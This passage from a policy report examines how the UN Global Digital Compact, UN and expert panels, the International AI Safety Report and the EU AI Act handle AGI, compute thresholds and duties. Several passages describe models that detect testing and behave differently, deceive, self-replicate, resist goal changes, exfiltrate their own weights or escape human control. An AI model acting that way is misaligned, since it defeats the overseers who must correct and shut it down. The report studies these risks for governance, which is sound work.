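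The Compact never uses the term "artificial general intelligence" and does not define "artificial intelligence", although governments committed to developing common definitions for data. It also sets no threshold based on what an AI system can do. It has a few numerical goals on other subjects, such as 50% more data for monitoring the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, but none for training compute, test scores or any other measure of AI. The same commitments therefore apply to a spam filter and to GPT-6 Astra. They would also apply to an AGI, but its arrival would trigger no new duty.

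### From the zero draft to the final text

The UN ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, Anna Karin Eneström and Chola Milambo, led the negotiations as co-facilitators. They released the first draft, called the zero draft, on April 1, 2024, according to the blog post *The Global Digital Compact* (2024). Digital Watch hosts the *Global Digital Compact* zero draft and *Global Digital Compact* Rev. 1 (2024), and the United Nations published *Global Digital Compact: rev. 2* (2024). The table compares these three drafts with the final text.

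| | Zero draft (April 1) | Revision 1 (May 15) | Revision 2 (June 26) | Final text (September 22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, frontier AI or advanced AI | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Existential risk or human control | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Mentions of "human oversight" | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| AI safety officials in the global dialogue | Government AI safety institutes | Officials responsible for AI safety | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
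| Scientific panel's reports | Every six months, plus early warnings if needed | No set frequency | Every year | No set frequency |
| Panel helps to define AI terms | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Non-military limit | On AI safety standards | None | On AI and cybersecurity | On the whole Compact |
| Fund for AI | $100 million | $100 million | No amount | Secretary-General to develop options |
| First review | 80th session | 81st session | 82nd session | 82nd session |

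The zero draft of the Compact did not mention AGI, but it did include some language closer to the subject that negotiators later cut. Under that draft, the global dialogue would include government AI safety institutes and promote standards developed through "national AI Safety Summits". The first of these summits, held in Britain in 2023, was about frontier AI, so the draft had an indirect link to the most capable models. Revision 1 no longer mentioned the summits or the institutes. Revision 2 still included a commitment to support compatible "safety standards as well as risk management", but the final text kept only a weaker version, a call for standards organizations to develop AI standards that uphold safety.

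The panel lost more after the zero draft, under which it would have reported every six months and given early warning when necessary. This was the closest any draft came to the advance planning that Sarma and colleagues recommend. The panel would also have helped to develop "AI definitions and taxonomies", so it could have proposed a shared definition of AGI. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) lists the removal of this task among the main changes in revision 2, along with the replacement of "scientific consensus" with "scientific understanding". The second change sets an easier goal, since scientists can improve their understanding of AGI without agreeing on when it will arrive.

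Negotiators still cared about risk. They added human oversight in revision 1, strengthened it in revision 2, and kept it in the final text. Human oversight can fall short of human control, though. People can oversee a loan-screening system by checking its decisions and correcting the bad ones. Much of the concern about AGI is that people might be unable to correct it, either because they no longer understood what it was doing or because it resisted. The Compact does not define oversight, so a government could claim that anything from a yearly audit to a reliable off switch qualifies.

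### Who asked for AGI

Before drafting began, the UN invited organizations to submit proposals for the Compact by April 30, 2023, according to a Digital Watch history of the process. Three came from people who worry about very capable AI, but only one of the three submissions mentioned AGI.

The submission *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, by Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a group that studies the future, warned against confusing AGI with the general-purpose AI of the time. Glenn argued that the conditions under which people first build AGI will determine whether a later superintelligence benefits humanity, and that an international treaty should therefore set those conditions. They might include continuous audits, a log of system changes similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, and an off switch that the AGI could not disable. In one scenario, the treaty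 would authorize Interpol to freeze an AGI that failed its audit or had no license.

Glenn argued for starting early because AGI might be possible within ten to twenty years, while a treaty with a working system of enforcement might take ten, twenty or more. Even if the treaty took only ten years from the deadline for submissions, it would not be in force until 2033. Several recent forecasts put AGI at about that date or earlier. Glenn also conceded that the task looks impossible, because the rules would have to keep up with AGI, apply worldwide and exist before AGI did. Rules with gaps could still help, since few companies can afford to build frontier models and most of them operate in a handful of countries.

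The submission had little chance of getting AGI into the Compact. Its recommendations are mostly for the European Union, which Glenn hoped would write the first draft of a treaty. It contains no wording for the Compact, so the co-facilitators would have had to write a sentence about AGI themselves.

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works to better prepare the UN for the future, made proposals that were easier to use. Its paper *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models* focuses on large models that can serve as the basis for many applications. It describes the alignment problem, which is that developers cannot reliably make such systems act in line with human values, and reports experts' concern that larger models could undermine human control over critical infrastructure. The institute asked for independent audits of "advanced AI systems", international sharing of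 information about accidents, and protection for whistleblowers, but did not ask the UN to name AGI. None of these three proposals is in the Compact's final text.

In its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about AI, asked for two new UN bodies and more funding for AI safety research. One body would be a panel of experts modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the other would be a forum where every country could discuss AI. They closely resemble the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue that governments agreed to set up. The institute was not solely responsible for this outcome, because the UN was already discussing a global advisory body on AI in 2021. But its submission shows that people worried about powerful AI could get much of what they wanted without using the term AGI.

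Three submissions are a small sample, since many other organizations sent proposals. The submissions also can't show what governments asked for in the negotiations. A delegation could have proposed a sentence about AGI that never appeared in a published draft.

### Why the Compact leaves AGI out

The drafts do not explain why the Compact omits the term AGI. Carnegie Council's *Unlocking Cooperation AI for All* transcribes a public discussion held just before the Compact's adoption, and the co-facilitators did not mention AGI in their opening remarks there. The Compact might omit the term because it needed the agreement of all UN members, gave priority to development, and left the assessment of future AI to a panel. These three facts are well documented, but their connection to the omission is an inference.

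#### Agreement among all members

Any of the UN's 193 members could hold up the text. Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024) explains that the third revision, from July 2024, went through a "silence procedure", which gave governments 72 hours to object. According to the blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), the section on AI governance changed more than any other between the second and third revisions. Days before governments adopted the Compact at the Summit of the Future, Eneström was still hoping for an agreement.

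Negotiators often reach agreement by making a text less specific, and they did so well beyond the Compact's provisions on AI. The zero draft called for a minimum internet speed of 10 megabits per second and for 80% of people to have basic digital skills. The final text calls for "sufficient speeds" and for "as many as possible" to have basic skills. Successive versions described the UN's role in governing AI as "central", "vital", "critical" and finally "important". A term as disputed as AGI would have been an obvious candidate for removal.

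The co-facilitators left AGI out of the zero draft, before governments had negotiated over any wording, so nobody needed to remove it. The need for agreement can explain this omission only if the co-facilitators expected objections and avoided the term in advance. That is plausible for experienced diplomats, but the changes between drafts don't prove it. They did, however, put other ambitious ideas in the zero draft, including a $100 million fund, and let governments negotiate them down.

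#### Priority for development

Governments describe the Compact as "development-oriented" and label nearly every commitment with the Sustainable Development Goals it serves. Four of the 14 paragraphs on AI (60 to 63) are entirely about spreading the ability to build and use it. At the Carnegie Council event, Milambo spoke of countries like Zambia that are "lagging behind" and of the 2.6 billion people without internet access. For a government in that position, getting too little AI may be a more pressing danger than AI becoming too powerful.

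The Compact's timetable may also have mattered. Many of its commitments run to 2030, the target year for the Sustainable Development Goals. Someone who expected AGI around mid-century would see little reason to mention it in such a document, while someone who expected it within a few years would see good reason to, since it could arrive before most of the commitments fall due.

A focus on development would explain a brief mention of AGI better than it explains the lack of any mention. The Compact mentions telemedicine and satellite orbits, and a sentence on AGI would have taken no more space. AGI is also relevant to development. Paragraph 53 notes AI's possible harm to employment, and a machine that could do most mental work would threaten countries that rely on exporting services such as call centers and programming.

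#### Leaving future AI to a panel

The strongest support for this explanation is the Compact's own wording. Governments promised to "assess the future directions and implications" of AI and created a scientific panel to evaluate its effects, risks and opportunities. They left how the panel would work to later talks in the General Assembly, and Eneström told the Carnegie Council audience that further decisions on AI governance in general would also be made there. It makes some sense for diplomats who can't judge forecasts of AGI to give the question to scientists and leave the answer out of a political text.

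Yet negotiators also removed the tasks that would have made the panel most useful for this purpose, including work on AI definitions. That was an odd choice if they wanted experts to settle what AGI means. They may have cut this work because they planned to decide the panel's duties later, which would also explain why the final text no longer says how often the panel must report. The Compact does not prevent the panel from studying AGI, and the panel has since published its first report.

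#### A lack of demand

It may also be that hardly anyone pressed for the term. The Simon Institute and the Future of Life Institute were among the organizations most likely to want AGI in the Compact, and both used other terms for their concerns. If groups devoted to the long-term risks of AI did not ask for it, governments with many other priorities had little reason to add it. This is also an inference, but unlike the need for agreement among members, it explains the term's absence from the first draft without assuming that anyone avoided it.

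### The review in 2027

Governments can revisit the Compact at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The zero draft provided for such a meeting every two years, starting in the session that ended in September 2026, but the final text provides for only one. AI has changed a great deal since governments adopted the Compact, and if Legg is right, minimal AGI will probably exist within about three months of the session's opening.

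Governments will use the meeting to assess progress towards the Compact's objectives and to identify "emerging opportunities and challenges" (paragraph 74). A review of progress alone would probably not cover AGI, since none of the objectives refers to it. The second purpose gives any government a basis for discussing AGI without first changing the text.

The room for such a discussion depends on decisions about the meeting's scope. Schoemaker, who heads work on digital and frontier technologies at a UN University research center, warns that a narrow review would cover only the Compact's own paragraphs and be "irrelevant" to the other arrangements for governing technology. These now include the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries led by China founded in Shanghai in July 2026, and Pax Silica, an American-led effort to coordinate the supply of materials and computing power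 for AI. Schoemaker wants the review to consider all these arrangements together, and proposes that countries evaluate one another's digital policies, as they already do with human rights. Peer review could make governments explain how they are preparing for more capable AI, but it would work less well for AI companies, which are not members of the UN.

The Compact's review might also become a place to negotiate about AI more directly. *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), from the civil-society digital policy project CADE, reports on a July 2025 draft of the resolution that would set up the panel and the dialogue. Under that draft, the diplomats in charge of the review would also lead negotiations between governments on AI governance.

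Preparations are at an early stage. The UN's online tracker, *Follow-up and review action 13*, lists data collection for the Secretary-General's progress report as the current step. The President of the General Assembly has until September 2027 to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who will lead talks on how to run the meeting. A new Secretary-General takes office on January 1, 2027, and will inherit the progress report. Governments can also raise AGI before the review, at the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair it in New York on May 3–4, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026).

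## How reports written for governments describe future AI

Diplomats left AGI out of the Global Digital Compact, but governments have since received three expert reports on where AI is heading. *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, from May 2025, is entirely about AGI. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the Compact called for, came out in July 2026 and mentions AGI once in its main text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, is about general-purpose AI and describes four scenarios for AI in 2030.

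Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, worked on all three reports. He sat on the panel behind the AGI report, co-chairs the UN scientific panel and chairs the Safety Report. Agreement among the reports therefore does not amount to three independent opinions. Their differences about AGI are more likely to come from their mandates and other authors than from the evidence.

### The report that names AGI

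The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents, set up an expert panel under Jerome Glenn, who in 2023 had asked the UN for a treaty on AGI. Besides Bengio, the members included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Lan Xue, a Chinese scholar of public policy.

*High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (The Millennium Project, 2025) reports that the panel defined AGI as AI systems that can match or surpass human intelligence across a broad range of tasks. The definition doesn't specify which people a system must match, on which tasks, or how reliably, so it is hard to tell when a system has met it. Glenn (2026) acknowledges in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the Council, that by a definition like this one, "some say we have achieved AGI".

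Glenn responded by dividing AGI into stages. "Early AGI" matches people at diverse mental tasks. "Mid AGI" can rewrite its own code and keep improving itself. In May 2026, he thought it could be two to five years away. "Later AGI" is the transition to a superintelligence beyond human control. This division keeps the warning relevant even if early AGI is already here. It also means that governments could no longer use the arrival of AGI, as the panel defined it, to judge whether the most dangerous stage was close.

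The panel warned that AGI could emerge "within this decade", which most readers would take to mean by about 2030. That is earlier than Glenn's 2023 estimate that AGI might be possible in ten to twenty years. But "could" is a weak claim, compatible with either a 5% or a 90% chance of AGI by 2030.

The panel made five proposals. Glenn's slides show where they stood a year later:

| Proposal | Purpose | Position in May 2026 |
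|---|---|---|
| Special session of the General Assembly | Debate AGI and the other four proposals | Glenn was still looking for member states to request one |
| Global observatory | Track AGI research and give governments early warnings | No progress listed |
| Certification system | Verify that AGI is secure, under control and not deceptive | No progress listed; Glenn suggested model laws for national licensing instead |
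| Framework convention | Agree on shared objectives, with flexible protocols for managing risks and sharing benefits | The Future of Life Institute was working on a draft treaty |
| UN agency for AGI | Oversee AGI, if a feasibility study supports the idea | Glenn suggested a draft resolution to get the study started |

The panel had access to senior people. The Millennium Project lists briefings at UN side events and a dinner with the President of the General Assembly. But everything on Glenn's list was a draft or an idea for discussion, and only governments can turn a private group's draft into a treaty. None of the areas of agreement from the UN's Geneva dialogue in July 2026 matches any of the five proposals.

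The UN scientific panel assesses AI every year and can publish briefs in between, which is some of what an observatory would do. But it has no specific duty to track AGI or issue early warnings, and governments had committed to creating it before Glenn's panel reported.

Headlines that attributed the warning to "the UN" overstated the report's standing. The Assembly's former presidents don't speak for it, and no government voted on the text. The panel submitted its report to the Assembly's president as advice to the UN. The report deserves weight because of who wrote it, but it is the opinion of a small group that the Council had asked specifically about AGI.

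### AGI under other names

The scientific panel has a firmer official basis. The General Assembly created it by resolution in 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who come from every region and serve for three years. But they serve in a personal capacity, and their report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the United Nations. Members had to agree broadly with the report but did not have to endorse every point.

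The panel mentions AGI near the beginning of its report, where it explains that the meaning of "AI" keeps changing. The term has referred to symbolic AI, machine learning, generative AI, agentic AI and "sometimes even artificial general intelligence or superintelligence". The panel doesn't define AGI or return to it.

The term appears only once more, in the reference list, in the title of *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. The panel uses one of the paper's results in the chapter on the economy. In a scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold, while wages fall sharply and labor's share of income drops from about 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks. Readers would learn that this scenario is about AGI only by checking the references.

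The panel treats the danger of losing control in the same way. It warns that reliable methods for keeping control of "highly autonomous AI systems" are lacking. It also describes a feedback loop in which AI writes much of the code for new AI, and says that control becomes harder if systems "might eventually outsmart humans". These are the main worries about AGI, but the panel does not specify a level of ability at which they would become urgent.

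In his slides, Glenn gives an explanation in words he attributes to Bengio. The panel had no working group on AGI, though one group covered misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Most members worried more about present harms, inequality, human rights and the environment, and both academics and members with industry ties resisted anything that seemed hypothetical. Bengio expected the report to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might result.

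This account is second-hand, and the expectation was wrong, because the published report discusses loss of control at some length. But the account still fits the way the panel worked. In the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the Geneva dialogue's opening, co-chair Maria Ressa said that a consensus of 40 people moves towards the center rather than the most alarming claim. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The near-absence of AGI from the report is therefore poor evidence that the panel's members think it is far away.

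### Trajectories without dates

The panel sets out its expectations for AI in three periods:

- In the short term, it expects larger models, wide use of models that reason step by step, and early agents that handle real tasks.
- In the medium term, it expects AI that understands cause and effect, coordinated networks of agents, and a merging of AI with robotics. It also expects mature tools for understanding how models work and established systems of governance.
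- In the long term, it expects agents that organize and improve themselves, "exponential acceleration of the technology", and AI that is deeply embedded in the economy as an actor in its own right.

The panel does not date any of the periods. The only source it cites for this outlook is a 2025 study based on interviews and group sessions with more than 270 researchers, whose title refers to what AI will look like in ten years. That might put the long term in the mid-2030s, but the panel does not adopt this timescale.

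The missing dates matter most for self-improvement. Glenn's "mid AGI" also improves itself, and he put it between 2028 and 2031. Lifland and colleagues expect AI systems to be better AI researchers than the best humans in 2027. The panel places self-improving agents in the long term, and a minister could reasonably assume that means several elections away. Yet the panel also reports that AI's role in AI research is already growing.

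The list also mixes forecasts with hopes. Larger models will probably arrive if companies keep paying for them, but governments would have to build the "established governance frameworks." The panel puts both in one sequence, which suggests that good governance will be in place before AI starts improving itself, though nothing in the report shows that events will happen in that order.

In every trajectory the report describes, progress continues. Bengio was more careful when he presented the report in Geneva. He told delegates that nobody has a "crystal ball" and that progress might continue at its current rate, level off or accelerate, although there was no sign of a slowdown.

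### The evidence dilemma

The panel's most useful idea for governments is the evidence dilemma. Governments that wait for conclusive evidence before making decisions about AI may miss the chance to prevent harm, but rules made early on weak evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. The panel took the idea from the International AI Safety Report, whose first edition described it in January 2025.

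AI can change a lot while a government prepares a rule. The panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of tasks that AI can finish. Suppose AI can finish one-hour tasks when a government starts work on a rule, and the government spends two years gathering evidence and writing it. When the rule takes effect, AI will be finishing 11-hour tasks if the length doubles every seven months, or 64-hour tasks if it doubles every four.

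Evidence about AI is also unusually hard to collect. The panel gives several reasons:

- Developers know far more about their models than governments do, and they mostly design the safety tests themselves.
- Models may have seen the answers to public tests during training.
- Tests quickly become too easy. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.
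- Some models can recognize that they are being tested and behave differently.

Better measurement would shorten the delay. The panel recommends tests in realistic environments, research into what happens inside models, and monitoring after release, including reports of serious incidents. It considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology suggests less urgency, because if AI takes decades to spread through the economy, governments will see most of its effects in time to respond. This argument is strong for jobs and productivity but weaker for dangers that don't depend on wide adoption. In April 2026, an Anthropic model that only selected organizations could use found serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers within weeks, including one that was 27 years old. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser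 that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. An attacker with the same model could have used such flaws long before AI had any visible effect on productivity.

The dilemma is worse for AGI because experts don't agree on what would count as evidence that it had arrived. Even with a clear definition, evidence would age quickly, as the panel's report shows. Its examples of progress in mathematics include gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The panel published its report on July 1, 2026, and on November 20 Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

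### What the Geneva dialogue did with the report

Five days after the report came out, governments discussed it at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held on July 6 and 7. The dialogue is a forum for exchanging views and does not make rules. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants.

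UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew three warnings from the report: that AI was advancing faster than institutions could adapt, that a few companies and countries controlled it, and that it was making truth harder to tell from falsehood. He called for common standards for frontier systems and a pledge on child safety. Neither he nor Bengio used the term AGI in their speeches.

Bengio also told governments that recommending policy was their job, not the panel's. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. Not making them probably helps the panel keep the trust of governments that disagree with one another, but it also means that nobody at the dialogue had the task of turning the evidence dilemma into a proposal.

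The diplomats who chaired the dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, summarized the results. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine which countries can benefit.
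- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The first two closely match the panel's finding that poorer countries need the capacity to shape AI and not just access to it. None of the four is about loss of control, the speed of progress or the evidence dilemma. The choice fits the earlier written consultations, in which governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues.

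There may not be many more chances to take up the rest. The panel's members have three-year terms, but the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more dialogue, in New York in May 2027. In a press release, the United Nations (2026) promised the panel's first comprehensive report for 2027. Before then, the panel plans shorter briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI governance. It has not named AGI as a subject, though it can add others.

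### Four scenarios for 2030

The *International AI Safety Report* began as a project of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and about 30 governments nominated advisers. The report covers general-purpose AI. The first edition distinguished this from AGI, a term with no agreed definition that usually means a possible future AI able to equal or surpass people at almost all mental tasks.

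The 2026 edition gives no date for AGI. For its outlook it draws on four scenarios from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, which published them in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030*. In outline they are:

| Scenario | Conditions | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | More computing power and data stop bringing large gains, and no new method replaces them | Does tasks that take a person hours, but still makes mistakes and relies on people for direction |
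| Progress slows | Returns diminish, or data, energy or money run short | A more useful assistant that still needs regular supervision |
| Progress continues | Computing power and methods keep improving at about the recent pace | Does professional work on a computer that would take a person about a month |
| Progress accelerates | AI speeds up AI research, or researchers make major breakthroughs | Matches or surpasses people in most or all mental abilities |

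The OECD treats all four scenarios as plausible. The last one effectively describes AGI without using the term, so a government that takes the scenarios seriously accepts that AGI is possible by 2030.

Part of the table is already out of date. In September 2026, seven months after the Safety Report came out, GPT-6 Astra could finish software tasks of about a working week. Progress could still stall, but now at a higher level, at least in software. If time horizons doubled only every seven months from then on, they would reach about three working years by the end of 2030. Progress in software would therefore have to slow sharply for AI to reach only the month-long tasks listed under "progress continues".

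But the OECD's scenarios cover professional work in general, and AI is less advanced in many fields other than software. In a field where time horizons are 100 times shorter than in software, the same growth would bring them to only about 60 hours by the end of 2030. The "Progress continues" scenario could therefore underestimate progress in programming and overestimate it in some other professions.

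### What scenarios add to a date, and what they leave out

Governments can check the conditions behind a scenario now, but they can't check a forecast such as "AGI by 2029" until 2029. Money, for example, isn't yet running short. The UN panel reports that investment by the largest cloud companies rose from about $150 billion in 2023 to a projected $770 billion in 2026. METR's investigation at Anthropic also gives some support to the main condition of the fastest scenario. Officials can tell which scenario is becoming more likely by following energy supply, investment and the automation of AI research, without first having to agree on what AGI means.

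Scenarios also draw attention to AI that falls short of AGI. A system that can do a month of professional work but fails at some ordinary tasks would not qualify as AGI under Legg's definition. It could still change the job market, and a government that had planned only around the date AGI arrives might not be ready.

The most serious omission is the probability of each scenario. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if progress accelerates, but would otherwise achieve nothing. It is worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above 2%. If the measure costs $20 billion, the chance has to be above 40%. A scenario described as "plausible" might have a probability of 3% or 60%, so the label may be enough to justify the $1 billion measure but doesn't show whether the $20 billion one is worthwhile. Readers may also treat four scenarios presented side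 by side as equally likely, or plan for the middle two because they look moderate.

Even if the right scenario were known, much would still be uncertain. The UN panel cites a survey in which economists and other experts forecast American productivity growth. The economists' median forecast for 2030 was 1.2% a year, rising to about 2% if AI advanced rapidly. But most of the disagreement was among people considering the same scenario, because they differed on how the job market would absorb AI. Governments' decisions add uncertainty because they can slow or speed up AI development.

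Experts' probability estimates would be imperfect, as past forecasts show, but they would reveal disagreements that a consensus text hides. The UN panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as agreement. The panel could ask each of its 40 members how likely they consider each of the OECD's scenarios, and publish the full range of answers before the dialogue in May 2027.

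## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, whereas the UN's scientific panel can only inform governments. The Act applies to any company that supplies AI models in the EU, wherever it is based. Its duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on August 2, 2025. The Act does not mention AGI. How strictly it treats a model depends on how much computation was used to train it and how it compares with the most advanced models. An AGI on sale in Europe would almost certainly face the Act's strictest rules for models. It is less clear whether the Act covers an AGI that its developer keeps for its own use.

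### What counts as a general-purpose AI model

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules. The definition of a general-purpose AI model is point 63 in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official list of the Act's terms. It has six parts:

- **"trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale"**: In self-supervision a model learns from raw data, for example by predicting the next word, without people labeling the answers. The words "including where" come before this phrase, so it is an example and not a requirement. A model built by some new method could still qualify.
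- **"displays significant generality"**: This is generality in the sense of a tool with many uses. The definition contains no comparison with people.
- **"capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks"**: The Act does not specify how many tasks, or how good a performance is competent.
- **"regardless of the way the model is placed on the market"**: A download, a paid online service and a phone app all count.
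- **"can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications"**: A model is a component. It becomes an AI system when someone adds other parts, such as a chat window.
- **An exception** for models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

A developer can't easily check whether a model has "significant generality", so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative criterion with two parts. The developer must have used more than 10^23 FLOP of compute to train the model, and the model must be able to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. Companies use roughly this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on a large amount of data.

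The Commission allows for exceptions to the criterion in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the criterion but isn't general-purpose, because it does only one task. A model that doesn't meet the criterion still counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do a wide range of tasks. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

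### When a model poses systemic risk

The Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. This risk comes from "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has such capabilities, which the Act presumes once training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

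A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP in training, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. European officials can therefore learn about a very large model before it exists, earlier than any test of the finished model would allow.

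The company can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It bears the burden of proving, with actual or forecast test results, that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones despite the compute used to train it. The duties of the stricter class apply while the Commission decides. The company cannot rely on good safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk rather than evidence that there is none. If the Commission accepts the company's case, the duties end, but the company must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

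The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, which is separate from the UN's. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the first criteria for this decision, including the number of parameters, the training data and the kinds of input and output. The Commission adds in its published answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

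These two procedures leave a gap. A model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the stricter class regardless of its training compute, but an original developer currently has to notify the Commission only if the model meets the 10^25 threshold. If a company built such a model with less compute, either the company would have to apply the stricter rules without being told to, or the Commission would have to find the model itself.

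### The duties at each level

The table combines the duties described in the guidelines with those in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, which reproduces this part of the Act. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

| Duty of the company | General-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
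| Inform businesses that build the model into their products | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No | Yes |
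| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks | No | Yes |

The open-source exemption requires a free license, public parameters and no charge for access. The five extra duties for models with systemic risk are the most relevant to AGI. Under them, a company must deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Serious incidents include deaths and major disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Office also counts as serious incidents the theft of a model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters outside the company's control.

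#### The Code of Practice and loss of control

Companies can show they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

The Code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to always assess four risks for models in the stricter class: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control, which is also the main worry about AGI, as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible sources include deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

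Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will manage such risks, and a Model Report on the particular model. Signatories send both to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. But signatories largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could reach different conclusions about equally dangerous models.

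Signing also doesn't prove that a company is obeying the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and creating no presumption of conformity. A company that refuses to sign must show by other means that it complies, and can expect more requests for information.

### Calculating training compute

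For a language model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the Commission accepts a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct each parameter takes about four more.

Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

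6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about seven times the criterion for a general-purpose model and a fourteenth of the threshold for systemic risk. If the model writes text and can do many tasks, its developer has the first five duties in the table. If the model is also open-source, its developer has only the two duties on copyright and training content.

A model with 400 billion parameters and the same data needs 50 times as much:

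6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The Act presumes that this model poses systemic risk, so its developer has all ten duties unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the compute threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The Commission allows a 30% error in estimates of training compute, but an error of that size would not change the result for either model.

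However, many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the compute needed to train them. If the 400-billion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the presumption would not apply.

The formula also covers only the training itself. For the 10^25 threshold, a company must add later training and any computation used to generate private training data, including data it discarded. If it generated 100 examples and kept the best 10, all 100 count. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score the main model's answers.

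A company that modifies another developer's model can become responsible for it. Under the Commission's indicative test, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the larger model above. Few companies currently do that much additional training, so almost all the responsibility stays with the original developer.

### Whether the Act would cover an AGI

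If everyone agreed that a new system was AGI and its developer began selling it in Europe, the system would easily meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. The developer would probably have used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, but even with less compute, the first AGI would presumably have high-impact capabilities. The developer would therefore have all ten duties, and the Commission would not have to decide whether the system was AGI.

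Agreement that the model was AGI would not in itself have any legal effect. Its developer would have the same duties as the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model. But measures against systemic risk must be proportionate to that risk, so safeguards that were adequate for the weaker model could fall short of what the law requires for the AGI.

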